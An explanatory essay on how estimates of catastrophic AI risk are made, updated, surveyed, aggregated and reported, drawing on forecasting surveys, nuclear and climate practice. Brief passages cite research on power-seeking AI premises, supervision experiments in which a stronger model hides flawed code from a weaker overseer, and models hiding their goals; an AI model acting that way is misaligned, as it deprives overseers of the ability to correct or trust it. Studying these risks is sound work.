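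Deference is hard to spot because people rarely say whose opinions they have taken into account. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 paper, reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models' answers probably reflect published polls of experts and choices the developers made in training. A person who raised their own figure because so many models agreed would be counting those polls a second time.

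### Fixed and rolling deadlines

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years and thinks the risk is the same each year. Out of 1,000 futures, about 51 end in catastrophe in the first five years and 49 in the last five. If the first five years pass without a catastrophe, 949 futures remain, and the forecaster's figure for the original deadline falls to 49 out of 949, or about 5 percent, even though their view of AI hasn't changed.

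If the forecaster keeps talking about "the next ten years", the deadline gets a year later every year and the figure stays at 10 percent. When Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", that period ended in September 2036. If he used the same words in 2031, it would end in 2041.

An estimate of the risk before a fixed deadline barely falls as safe years pass if most of the danger comes late. Suppose the risk over ten years is 10 percent, or 100 catastrophes in 1,000 possible futures. If only 5 of the 100 happen in the first five years, because dangerous systems aren't expected until later, the risk after five safe years is 95 out of 995, or 9.5 percent. If 90 of them happen in the first five years, it falls to 10 out of 910, or 1.1 percent. A person who still says 10 percent halfway to the deadline may therefore have failed to account for the time that has passed, or may have expected the early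 years to be safe all along. Their original estimate for each half would show which.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about how dangerous the world is. Suppose the forecaster's 10 percent was an average of two equally likely possibilities, one with no risk and one with a 20 percent risk every ten years. Five years without a catastrophe are slightly more likely if there is no risk, so the probability of no risk rises from 50 to about 53 percent, and the rolling ten-year figure falls from 10 to 9.4 percent.

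### Changes that a steady total hides

A forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to advanced AI by 2050 and a 25 percent risk of catastrophe if it comes. Her total is 10 percent. A year later she gives 80 percent to advanced AI and 12.5 percent to catastrophe if it comes, and her total is still 10 percent:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10

She now thinks the technology is twice as likely to arrive and half as dangerous if it does. This large change matters to anyone planning for a world with advanced AI, but a journalist who asked only for her p(doom) would report that her view hadn't changed.

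Something like this may have happened among AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, reports that researchers in the 2022 survey saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047, yet the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5 percent. Researchers may have become less worried about what such machines would do. But the main version of the extinction question has no deadline, so expecting such machines twelve years sooner needn't change anyone's answer.

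### Splitting a change across steps

When a total is the product of several steps, the change in the total is a product as well. Divide each step's new probability by its old one, and the ratios multiply to the overall change:

new total / old total = (new p₁ / old p₁) × (new p₂ / old p₂) × …

In the last example the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which multiply to 1. Percentage points are a poor guide here, because a rise from 10 to 20 percent doubles the total, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent increases it by only an eighth.

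Superforecasters estimated the probability of each of Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI in both 2022 and 2023. The product of their median estimates for the first three premises rose to 1.46 times its 2022 value, while the product for the last three fell to 0.16 times its 2022 value. They had become more convinced that dangerous systems would be built and would be hard to align, and much less convinced that disaster would follow. The product of all six medians fell to about a quarter of its 2022 value, but the group's direct estimate of the overall probability rose.

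Carlsmith raised his overall probability from 5 percent to over 10 percent in 2022 without giving new probabilities for the premises. We can still use his old ones to narrow down which changes could explain the increase. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if he had become certain of one premise and left the rest unchanged.

| Premise | 2021 probability | Product if this premise were certain |
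|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced, agentic systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Deployed systems cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

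A change to one premise alone could have taken the total past 10 percent only if premise 3 or premise 5 had risen from 40 to about 78 percent. Even if he had become certain of both of the first two premises, the total would have reached only 9.9 percent. So unless he added a lot for catastrophes outside the six premises, he must have become more worried about at least one of the last four. The change needn't have been dramatic, since raising each of the first five premises by about 15 percent of its value (from 40 to 46 percent, for example) also doubles the product.

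Carlsmith suggests a reason for the change in a later essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk". His total of 5 percent, with a 65 percent chance of the systems existing by 2070, implied that if he saw machines better than people at science and strategy, he would be about 92 percent sure that all would be well. He realized he would be more frightened than that. If he kept the 65 percent, a total above 10 percent means that his estimate of the risk given such systems rose from about 8 percent to over 15 percent.

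Readers still can't tell from that which of his probabilities for premises 2 to 6 changed. They would need his new probabilities for the same six premises, with the same 2070 deadline, and whatever he now adds for other routes. They would also need to know which changes came from events since 2021 and which from rethinking the same evidence.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about the rule that a coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The rule assumes that they expect to learn from evidence and not forget any.

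Someone can predict the direction of a change without breaking the rule. A person who is 99 percent sure who won an election should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make them more confident. The 99 percent chance of rising one point balances the 1 percent chance of falling 99 points.

Carlsmith applies the rule to people who become alarmed each time a better AI model appears. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50 percent if it were and 10 percent if it weren't. Their figure today should be

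0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42

But they may say 10 percent today, because the model is far away and hard to feel anything about. Or they may reason that a scary model would raise their figure to 20 percent, which gives an overall figure of 18 percent. When the model arrives, they jump to 50 percent. Carlsmith objects that they already expected the model to be impressive. If they can predict both the model and their own reaction to it, they should be more worried now. He says he has made this mistake himself.

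The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. The chance that a credence will ever grow to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1/*x*, because otherwise the average of the future credences would be above the present one. Someone at 1 percent should see at most an even chance of ever reaching 2 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10 percent. At David Thorstad's figure of 0.00002 percent, the chance of ever reaching 0.2 percent is at most one in 10,000. The limit applies equally to pessimists, so a person who is 99.99 percent sure of doom should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

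Within those limits, some people should expect to become more worried even though they think disaster unlikely. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys. A boat is heading down a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. A mile on, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall, and no sign if there is one. They should be 80 percent confident that their estimate will rise to 10 percent and 20 percent confident that it will drop to zero.

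Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. Their worry should rise slowly as the technology gets closer, then fall once it turns out well. But the expected rise in the example is only two points, so a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50 percent has either noticed something else or misjudged the risk earlier.

One good objection to using the rule this way is that future fear may be less reliable than present judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith accepts this and calls it a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self about AI because that person will have seen more, and he thinks he should defer just as much if his future self turns out to be calmer. But the rule only shows that the present figure and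 the predicted one are inconsistent, not which of them to correct.

Another objection is that people don't have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might learn. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the chance that the next president is a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, the second answer should have been almost impossible, but nobody would conclude much from it except that the person was making up numbers. He also reports that his own worry about AI varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations dominate on different days.

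The rule could even do harm if people felt bound by their old figures. Someone who once said 0.00002 percent and now believes 20 percent has changed their mind in a way they once thought almost impossible. The right response may be to admit that the old figure was wrong. Carlsmith says this about his own 5 percent, and recommends saying "oops" rather than moving gradually towards the new figure to look consistent.

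The rule also applies only to a fixed event. "Catastrophe within the next ten years" is a different event every year, so a forecaster who expects the danger to begin in the 2040s can coherently predict that their ten-year figure will rise.

### Changing one's mind too often

A figure that keeps changing without getting closer to 0% or 100% is also suspicious. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test for this that uses only the sequence of credences, so it requires no judgment about what the news meant.

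They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty at a credence of *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100. For a coherent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single change from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

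(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

By the expected-credence rule, the average value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 percent, then goes to 0 or 100 percent on the second toss, and the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which the two tosses remove entirely.

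Now take someone who reports p(doom) figures of 10, 20, 10, 30 and 10 percent for the same event and the same calendar deadline. The movement is

0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.10

Their figure is back at 10 percent, so their uncertainty is 0.09, the same as at the start. A coherent person who starts at 10 percent should expect a total movement of only 0.09 by the time they learn the truth, and this person has already moved more than that.

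This still proves nothing, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a coherent person who starts at 10 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of a total movement above 1.64. The sequence would have to repeat 17 times to reach that total. Their cutoff is deliberately cautious because it allows for the worst possible pattern of news.

Carlsmith's limit gives a tighter check on this pattern. A coherent person at 10 percent has at most a 1/2 chance of reaching 20. The same limit, applied to their credence in survival, gives at most an 8/9 chance of then falling back to 10. The next two swings have chances of at most 1/3 and 7/9, so the chance of all four is at most about 12 percent. Swings like these are unusual for a coherent person but far from impossible. Among dozens of public figures, a few might show them by luck, for example if one alarming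 demonstration turned out to be faked and then a second one did too.

Noise is a more likely explanation if the person can't name any news that prompted the change. Random errors in reporting a credence always increase its expected movement. Inattention to news is harder to detect, because a coherent person's figure can also barely move, creeping down by tiny amounts through a long run of quiet years.

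The test works better on many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. They recommend a total movement of at least 3 for their main statistical test, which would take 30 sequences like the one above. A forecaster doesn't have 30 separate p(doom)s to test, but their record on shorter-term questions about AI could show whether they tend to overreact.

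### How the surveys of AI researchers moved

A group's figure can change even if none of its members changes their mind, because different people may answer each time. The AI Impacts surveys, the longest series on AI researchers' views of extinction, show how hard it is to tell whether a change comes from different opinions or different respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results for 2022 and 2023. Portfolio reports the results of the next survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

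| Survey | Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2022 | Inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
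| December 2024 | Future AI advances | – | 18.3% | 10% |
| December 2024 | All three wordings combined | 1,489 | 18.2% | – |

Surveys should be compared only on questions with the same wording. Comparing the 10 percent given for loss of control in 2022 with the 5 percent given for AI advances in 2023 would suggest that worry had halved, when the answers to each question had hardly changed.

AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues for its 2023 survey, up from two in 2022, and reports that the number of participants rose from about 700 to 2,778. But the mean for AI advances moved by only half a point, well within what chance would produce with 149 answers in 2022.

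The median then doubled, from 5 to 10 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift in a few answers can move the median from one round number to the next. In the December 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent across the three wordings. If researchers who gave such answers were 5 percent more likely than their colleagues to respond, the true share would be slightly below half.

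The means changed less. The three 2023 wordings combined give a mean of about 16.6 percent, compared with 18.2 percent a year later. If the later answers were as spread out as the earlier ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 30. So the two groups of respondents probably did differ, though modestly.

It is less clear whether researchers as a whole became more worried. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, and the December 2024 analysis left out nearly a quarter of the responses because AI Impacts had invited those respondents by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers publish less and less in the venues from which invitees are drawn.

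In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a skewed set of respondents explains little of the 2023 result. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. She did find that women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but gave higher probabilities of extinction.

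Christiano put rough numbers on the problem in January 2024, in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving a 10 percent chance of such an outcome would be about 20 percent rather than 40. He thought an effect that large was implausible. If nobody had changed their mind, a rise from his 40 percent to the later 51 percent would require worried researchers' willingness to respond to have grown by about half relative to everyone else's. That seems like a large increase for a vague invitation to produce, but a smaller shift could explain part of the rise.

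A self-selected audience can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it started, three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. The event's question was nearly the same as the researchers', but it included the word "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from ranges. The event also came more than two years later, so we can't attribute the gap to the audience alone.

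Researchers answered the newest survey 21 months before AI Impacts published it, so its higher median was not a response to the warnings made in the month of publication. Readers could easily have taken it as one, because Jacob Coxon resigned that same month.

### When worried and sceptical forecasters argued

To see whether people change their minds, researchers have to question the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament. After months of paid debate, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

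In 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study included 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other. The worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

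The lack of movement in both groups is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness. A coherent person should change their figure only if an argument surprises them, and many of these people had heard the main arguments before. A sceptic who already knew that well-informed experts put the risk at 20 percent, and roughly why, had little reason to change their figure on hearing it again. If the arguments were new to them, stubbornness is a more likely explanation. The institute could tell these explanations apart by asking participants beforehand which arguments they expected to hear and how much a good case for each would change their figure.

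## How to report a risk estimate

Asking the same people regularly and publishing the exact questions makes it easier to see why a group's estimate changed. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

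### What the expert panel reported

The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause and another for a catastrophe caused by AI. An event counted as a catastrophe if more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it.

They also answered under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines the experts' conditional medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with their unconditional medians from the institute's AIRO announcement.

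| Catastrophe | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| From AI, by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| From AI, by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | – | 4.2% | – |
| From any cause, by 2100 | – | 10% | 15% |

This table is much more useful than a single p(doom). Someone who expects rapid progress can look at the last column, and someone who worries about nuclear war can see how much risk the experts attribute to causes other than AI. The institute summarizes the table as a fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

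The definition of the event, at least as the institute summarizes it, has a small flaw because it doesn't clearly exclude ordinary deaths. About 4 percent of people die in an ordinary five-year period, so if a forecaster counted those deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill only another 6 percent to reach the 10 percent threshold.

Respondents in Wave 9 also estimated the chance of a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

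An early mistake with LEAP shows why the exact question has to appear beside the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the forecasters' answers about slow and rapid progress as the probability of each scenario, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. Someone could expect 25 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" and still be certain that most would choose something else. Readers noticed the problem, titotal wrote a full explanation, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

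### Asking AI models every week

AIRO, the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, replaces the panel with four AI models. The institute picks the highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

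The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four.

The questions cover harms of increasing severity. The lower thresholds can be met by deaths or by equivalent illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The highest is a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. On 10 September the median for a catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are higher than the experts' medians, even for rapid progress.

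Harford gives the 2050 figure as less than 5 percent. A later weekly run may have produced a lower figure, so anyone who quotes AIRO should give the date of the run.

To see how faster progress would affect the risk, the institute has each model forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead. The model then estimates the risk assuming a score that, by its own forecast, has only a one in four chance of being beaten (the 75th percentile). This raised the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

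The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. This skill is recent, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat teams of AI forecasters in all four comparisons that the forecasting site Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The institute acknowledges that AIRO's forecasts differ from those on the benchmark.

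*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually as models get smarter. Alexander also reports that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. He counts among their failures the 5 percent chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

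The institute is looking for a way to test whether AI forecasters can predict the effects of a decision. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. They can then compare a forecast with what the change did, which nobody can do with a real treaty.

AIRO's median can also move even if no model's forecast changes. At launch, Opus 5's forecast for 2050 was 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 percent. If a new model replaces one of the four, the median may jump because the group has changed, just as it can when different researchers answer a survey. Showing each model's forecast separately, as the dashboard does, lets readers see when this happens.

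### What small disasters reveal about large ones

Forecasters can build a track record on AIRO's lower rungs, but using small disasters to estimate the risk of extinction also requires knowing how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that AI causes ten disasters in a century that each kill at least 1,000 people, and that one of the ten kills at least 10,000. In this example, disasters at least ten times as large are ten times rarer. If that pattern continued up to 800 million deaths, about 10 percent of humanity, a disaster at least that large would be 80,000 times rarer than one that killed at least 10,000, and we should expect one every 80,000 centuries.

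If the century had three disasters instead of ten, and one still killed at least 10,000 people, each tenfold increase in deaths would make disasters only three times rarer. The same calculation would then give about one catastrophe every 220 centuries. Removing seven small disasters raises the estimated risk of a huge one more than 300-fold, because a larger share of the remaining disasters were big. Nobody could reliably estimate how much rarer disasters become as they get larger from so few cases.

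The LessWrong post *Forecasting AI overview* recommends starting from the record of past catastrophes and extinctions, because most expert forecasters consider such a record a strong baseline. That seems reasonable for pandemics and wars, which people have seen at both small and large scales, but less so for an AI takeover, which nobody has seen at any scale.

The forecasters' answers also suggest that people who worry more about small disasters don't necessarily worry more about large ones. In Wave 9, the superforecasters gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts did. But in the 2022 tournament, other superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

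Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of people by 2100. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the medians as about 2.1 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. Their medians for extinction were 0.38 and 3 percent, which suggests they thought roughly a fifth to a quarter of such catastrophes would kill everyone. If the same share applied to the LEAP experts' 5 percent, their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about 1 percent. This is a rough guess about what the LEAP experts believe, and asking them would be better.

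Evidence from the next few years may not resolve much of the disagreement either. In the institute's study, worried and sceptical forecasters looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

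### How nuclear engineers report risk

For decades, nuclear engineers have published estimates of a reactor's total risk alongside the causes of that risk. They use event trees and fault trees to find the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor's core, and estimate how often each part fails. Since those failure rates are uncertain, they calculate the total many times with different plausible values.

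In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of five nuclear plants. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the mean estimate of core damage from faults inside the plant was about 4 in 100,000 per year, with a 90 percent range from about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. The study also broke this estimate down by cause, and a loss of all alternating-current power accounted for about two-thirds of it. The study assessed earthquakes and fires separately, so a reader has to add those estimates to get the plant's whole risk.

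This format lets an engineer see what to fix. A forecaster who lists pathways should give the mean for each, because the means add up to the mean for the total, but medians generally don't.

The history of these reports shows the danger of relying on the total alone. The executive summary of the first large American study, in 1975, compared the danger from nuclear plants to the danger from meteorites. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The accident involved small leaks and operators' mistakes, which the 1975 study had identified as important, so the study's list of causes turned out to be more useful than its reassuring total.

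A p(doom) report can copy the layout but has little data to put in it. Engineers know how often a backup diesel generator fails to start because they have tested thousands of them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to take over, or of governments trying to shut them down.

The MIT and Queensland study of 24 AI risks estimates each risk separately and gives no total. The researchers say the risks overlap too much to combine, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study estimates each risk both with no further measures and with "pragmatic mitigations", which *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* defines as sensible, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. With the mitigations, the number of risks given at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe falls from 18 to 5. That count is a crude measure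 of the benefit, because a risk that falls from 10.1 to 9.9 percent changes it as much as one that falls from 19 to 9 percent.

Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks this high as intolerable. Surry's chance of core damage is 4 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.02 percent over five years, and most core damage would kill far fewer than a million people. Even if the experts' 10 percent were fifty times too high, the AI risk would be 0.2 percent, ten times Surry's. The comparison is fair as long as readers remember that the Surry figure comes largely from equipment records and the AI figure from opinion.

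### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reports separately how likely something is and how well scientists understand it. It defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" as at least 90 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1 percent. It rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

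Someone can give a 50 percent chance to a fair coin landing heads and a 50 percent chance to doom from AI, but have high confidence in the first figure and little in the second.

The IPCC usually gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. In its 2021 report, it wrote that it couldn't rule out a sea-level rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, because nobody understands ice sheets well enough. It marked this "low confidence" and gave no probability. If AI forecasters followed the same practice, many would describe how AI could cause extinction but give no probability.

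Forecasters can keep the number and add a separate statement of their confidence in it. A government still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and a poor estimate marked as poor is more useful to officials than a phrase like "can't be ruled out", whose meaning they have to guess.

AI forecasters can also copy how the IPCC handles policy. It gives a best estimate of warming for each of several emissions scenarios and leaves the choice between them to governments, instead of publishing one overall forecast that includes a guess about what governments will do. In the 2021 report, these estimates range from 1.4 to 4.4°C by the end of the century. Climate scientists can check the physics behind the estimates against a long record of measurements, but AI forecasters have no such record for how a treaty would affect the risk of takeover.

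### Ratings and calculations by AI developers

AI companies mostly report risk by pathway and in words. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says the companies' evaluations mainly cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. Some companies also rate the risk from misalignment. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

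The change from "very low" to "low" shows readers the direction of the change but not its size. If "very low" meant anything below 1 percent and "low" meant 1 to 5 percent, the risk might have risen from 0.9 to 1.1 percent, or from one in a million to 5 percent. The new rating could also mean that the company had become less sure of its evidence while its best estimate stayed the same. The IPCC reports likelihood and confidence separately for this reason.

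A company's risk rating for a model is narrower than its p(doom). In a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used "very low" for the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That rating covers one model and one pathway. A company could honestly rate every model it released "very low" and still think the industry was quite likely to cause a disaster. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", but it didn't attach a probability to that warning.

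Fixed definitions of probability terms would help, but only if they appear next to the terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers understood the term better when the sentence included the percentages.

Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT want companies that plan to build a superintelligent system to first calculate the probability of losing control of it. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Compton later told an interviewer that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

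Tegmark's group tried to show how such a calculation might begin. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in several games and measured how the supervisor's success depended on the gap in skill, expressed in Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With a gap of 400 points, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 percent of the time when the stronger model hid a flaw in computer code.

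Nobody has a theory that predicts a model's chance of escaping from a company based on its success at hiding flawed code in a game, whereas the physicists in 1945 could calculate how quickly burning air would lose heat. The result would also depend on the choice of game, as the gap between 52 and 10 percent shows. Still, the proposal would make a company state which system it means, how it plans to supervise that system and what it assumes about the system's abilities. Outsiders could then change one of those assumptions and see how the result changes, which they can't do when a company only calls the risk "low" without giving its assumptions.

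### Summarizing a group

Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 1, 10 and 90 percent. Their mean is 34 percent and their median is 10. Another method takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1/99, 1/9 and 9:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) = 0.216

Odds of 0.216 correspond to a probability of 0.216 / 1.216, or about 18 percent. A journalist could therefore report the same group's risk as 10, 18 or 34 percent without an arithmetic error.

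The mean is the figure a government needs, just as it is when a single forecaster is unsure which of several models of the world is right. But it is a misleading description of what a typical forecaster believes, because the most worried forecaster contributes 30 of its 34 percentage points.

The median gives the middle of the group's estimates but not how far the others are from it. It would still be 10 percent if the most worried forecaster lowered their estimate from 90 to 11 percent.

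The geometric mean of odds gives very small estimates a lot of influence. If the least worried forecaster lowered their estimate from 1 percent to one in a million, the pooled estimate would drop from 18 percent to 1 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

This method has the advantage of giving the same answer whether people combine their views before or after seeing new evidence. If all three forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, which raises the combined probability from 18 to 30 percent. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. The forecasters get 38 percent if they update first and then average, but 50 percent if they average the original figures and then double the odds.

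A report that surveys only three people should print all three answers. A larger survey can print the median, the mean and the range of the middle half of the answers. When it compares its results with another survey's, it should use the same statistic, since the MIT study reports means and LEAP reports medians.

None of these methods works well on all-things-considered views, because they count some people's evidence more than once. Suppose the three forecasters hear each other's answers and each moves halfway to the mean, giving 17, 22 and 62 percent. The mean is still 34 percent, but the median has more than doubled to 22 percent and the geometric mean of odds is now equivalent to 31 percent. The forecasters also seem to agree much more than before, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

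A survey should therefore collect independent impressions and combine those. Each person can then take the combined figure into account once. AIRO can't fully separate independent impressions from estimates influenced by others, because its models search the web and may find LEAP's results. Averaging AIRO with LEAP might therefore count the experts twice.

### A form to fill in

The form below is for a forecaster's own estimate. Every number in it is invented.

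| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from people |
| Dates | Estimate made on 1 October 2026; deadline 31 December 2050 |
| Total risk | 9% |
| Risk under each policy | No new rules: 12%. Compulsory outside testing: 7%. Enforced treaty limiting the largest systems: 2% |
| Chance of each policy | 50%, 40% and 10%. Adopting a policy would reveal nothing about how dangerous AI is |
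| Pathways, by first decisive cause | Loss of control 5%, misuse 2%, war 0.5%, other 1.5% |
| Overlap | There is a 1.7% chance of a catastrophe in which more than one named pathway plays a part |
| Range | 3–20%. I see an 80% chance that a year of full-time study would leave my figure in this range |
| Independent impression | 15%. Every other line allows for the views of people who disagree with me |
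| Confidence | Low. The figures are judgements, with no close precedent and no tested model |
| What would change the total | If outside testers catch a leading model hiding its goals by the end of 2028 (30% likely), 16%. If they don't, 6% |
| Last change | Up from 7% a year ago, because a treaty looks less likely (10%, down from 30%) and no new rules more likely (50%, up from 30%). The risk under each policy hasn't changed |

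A reader can check the total in three ways, from the policies, the pathways and the possible news:

0.50 × 12 + 0.40 × 7 + 0.10 × 2 = 9

5 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 9

0.30 × 16 + 0.70 × 6 = 9

Last year's total also follows from last year's chances of each policy, since 0.30 × 12 + 0.40 × 7 + 0.30 × 2 = 7. The forecaster would have been wrong to blame the rise on an alarming new model, because the risk under each policy had not changed.

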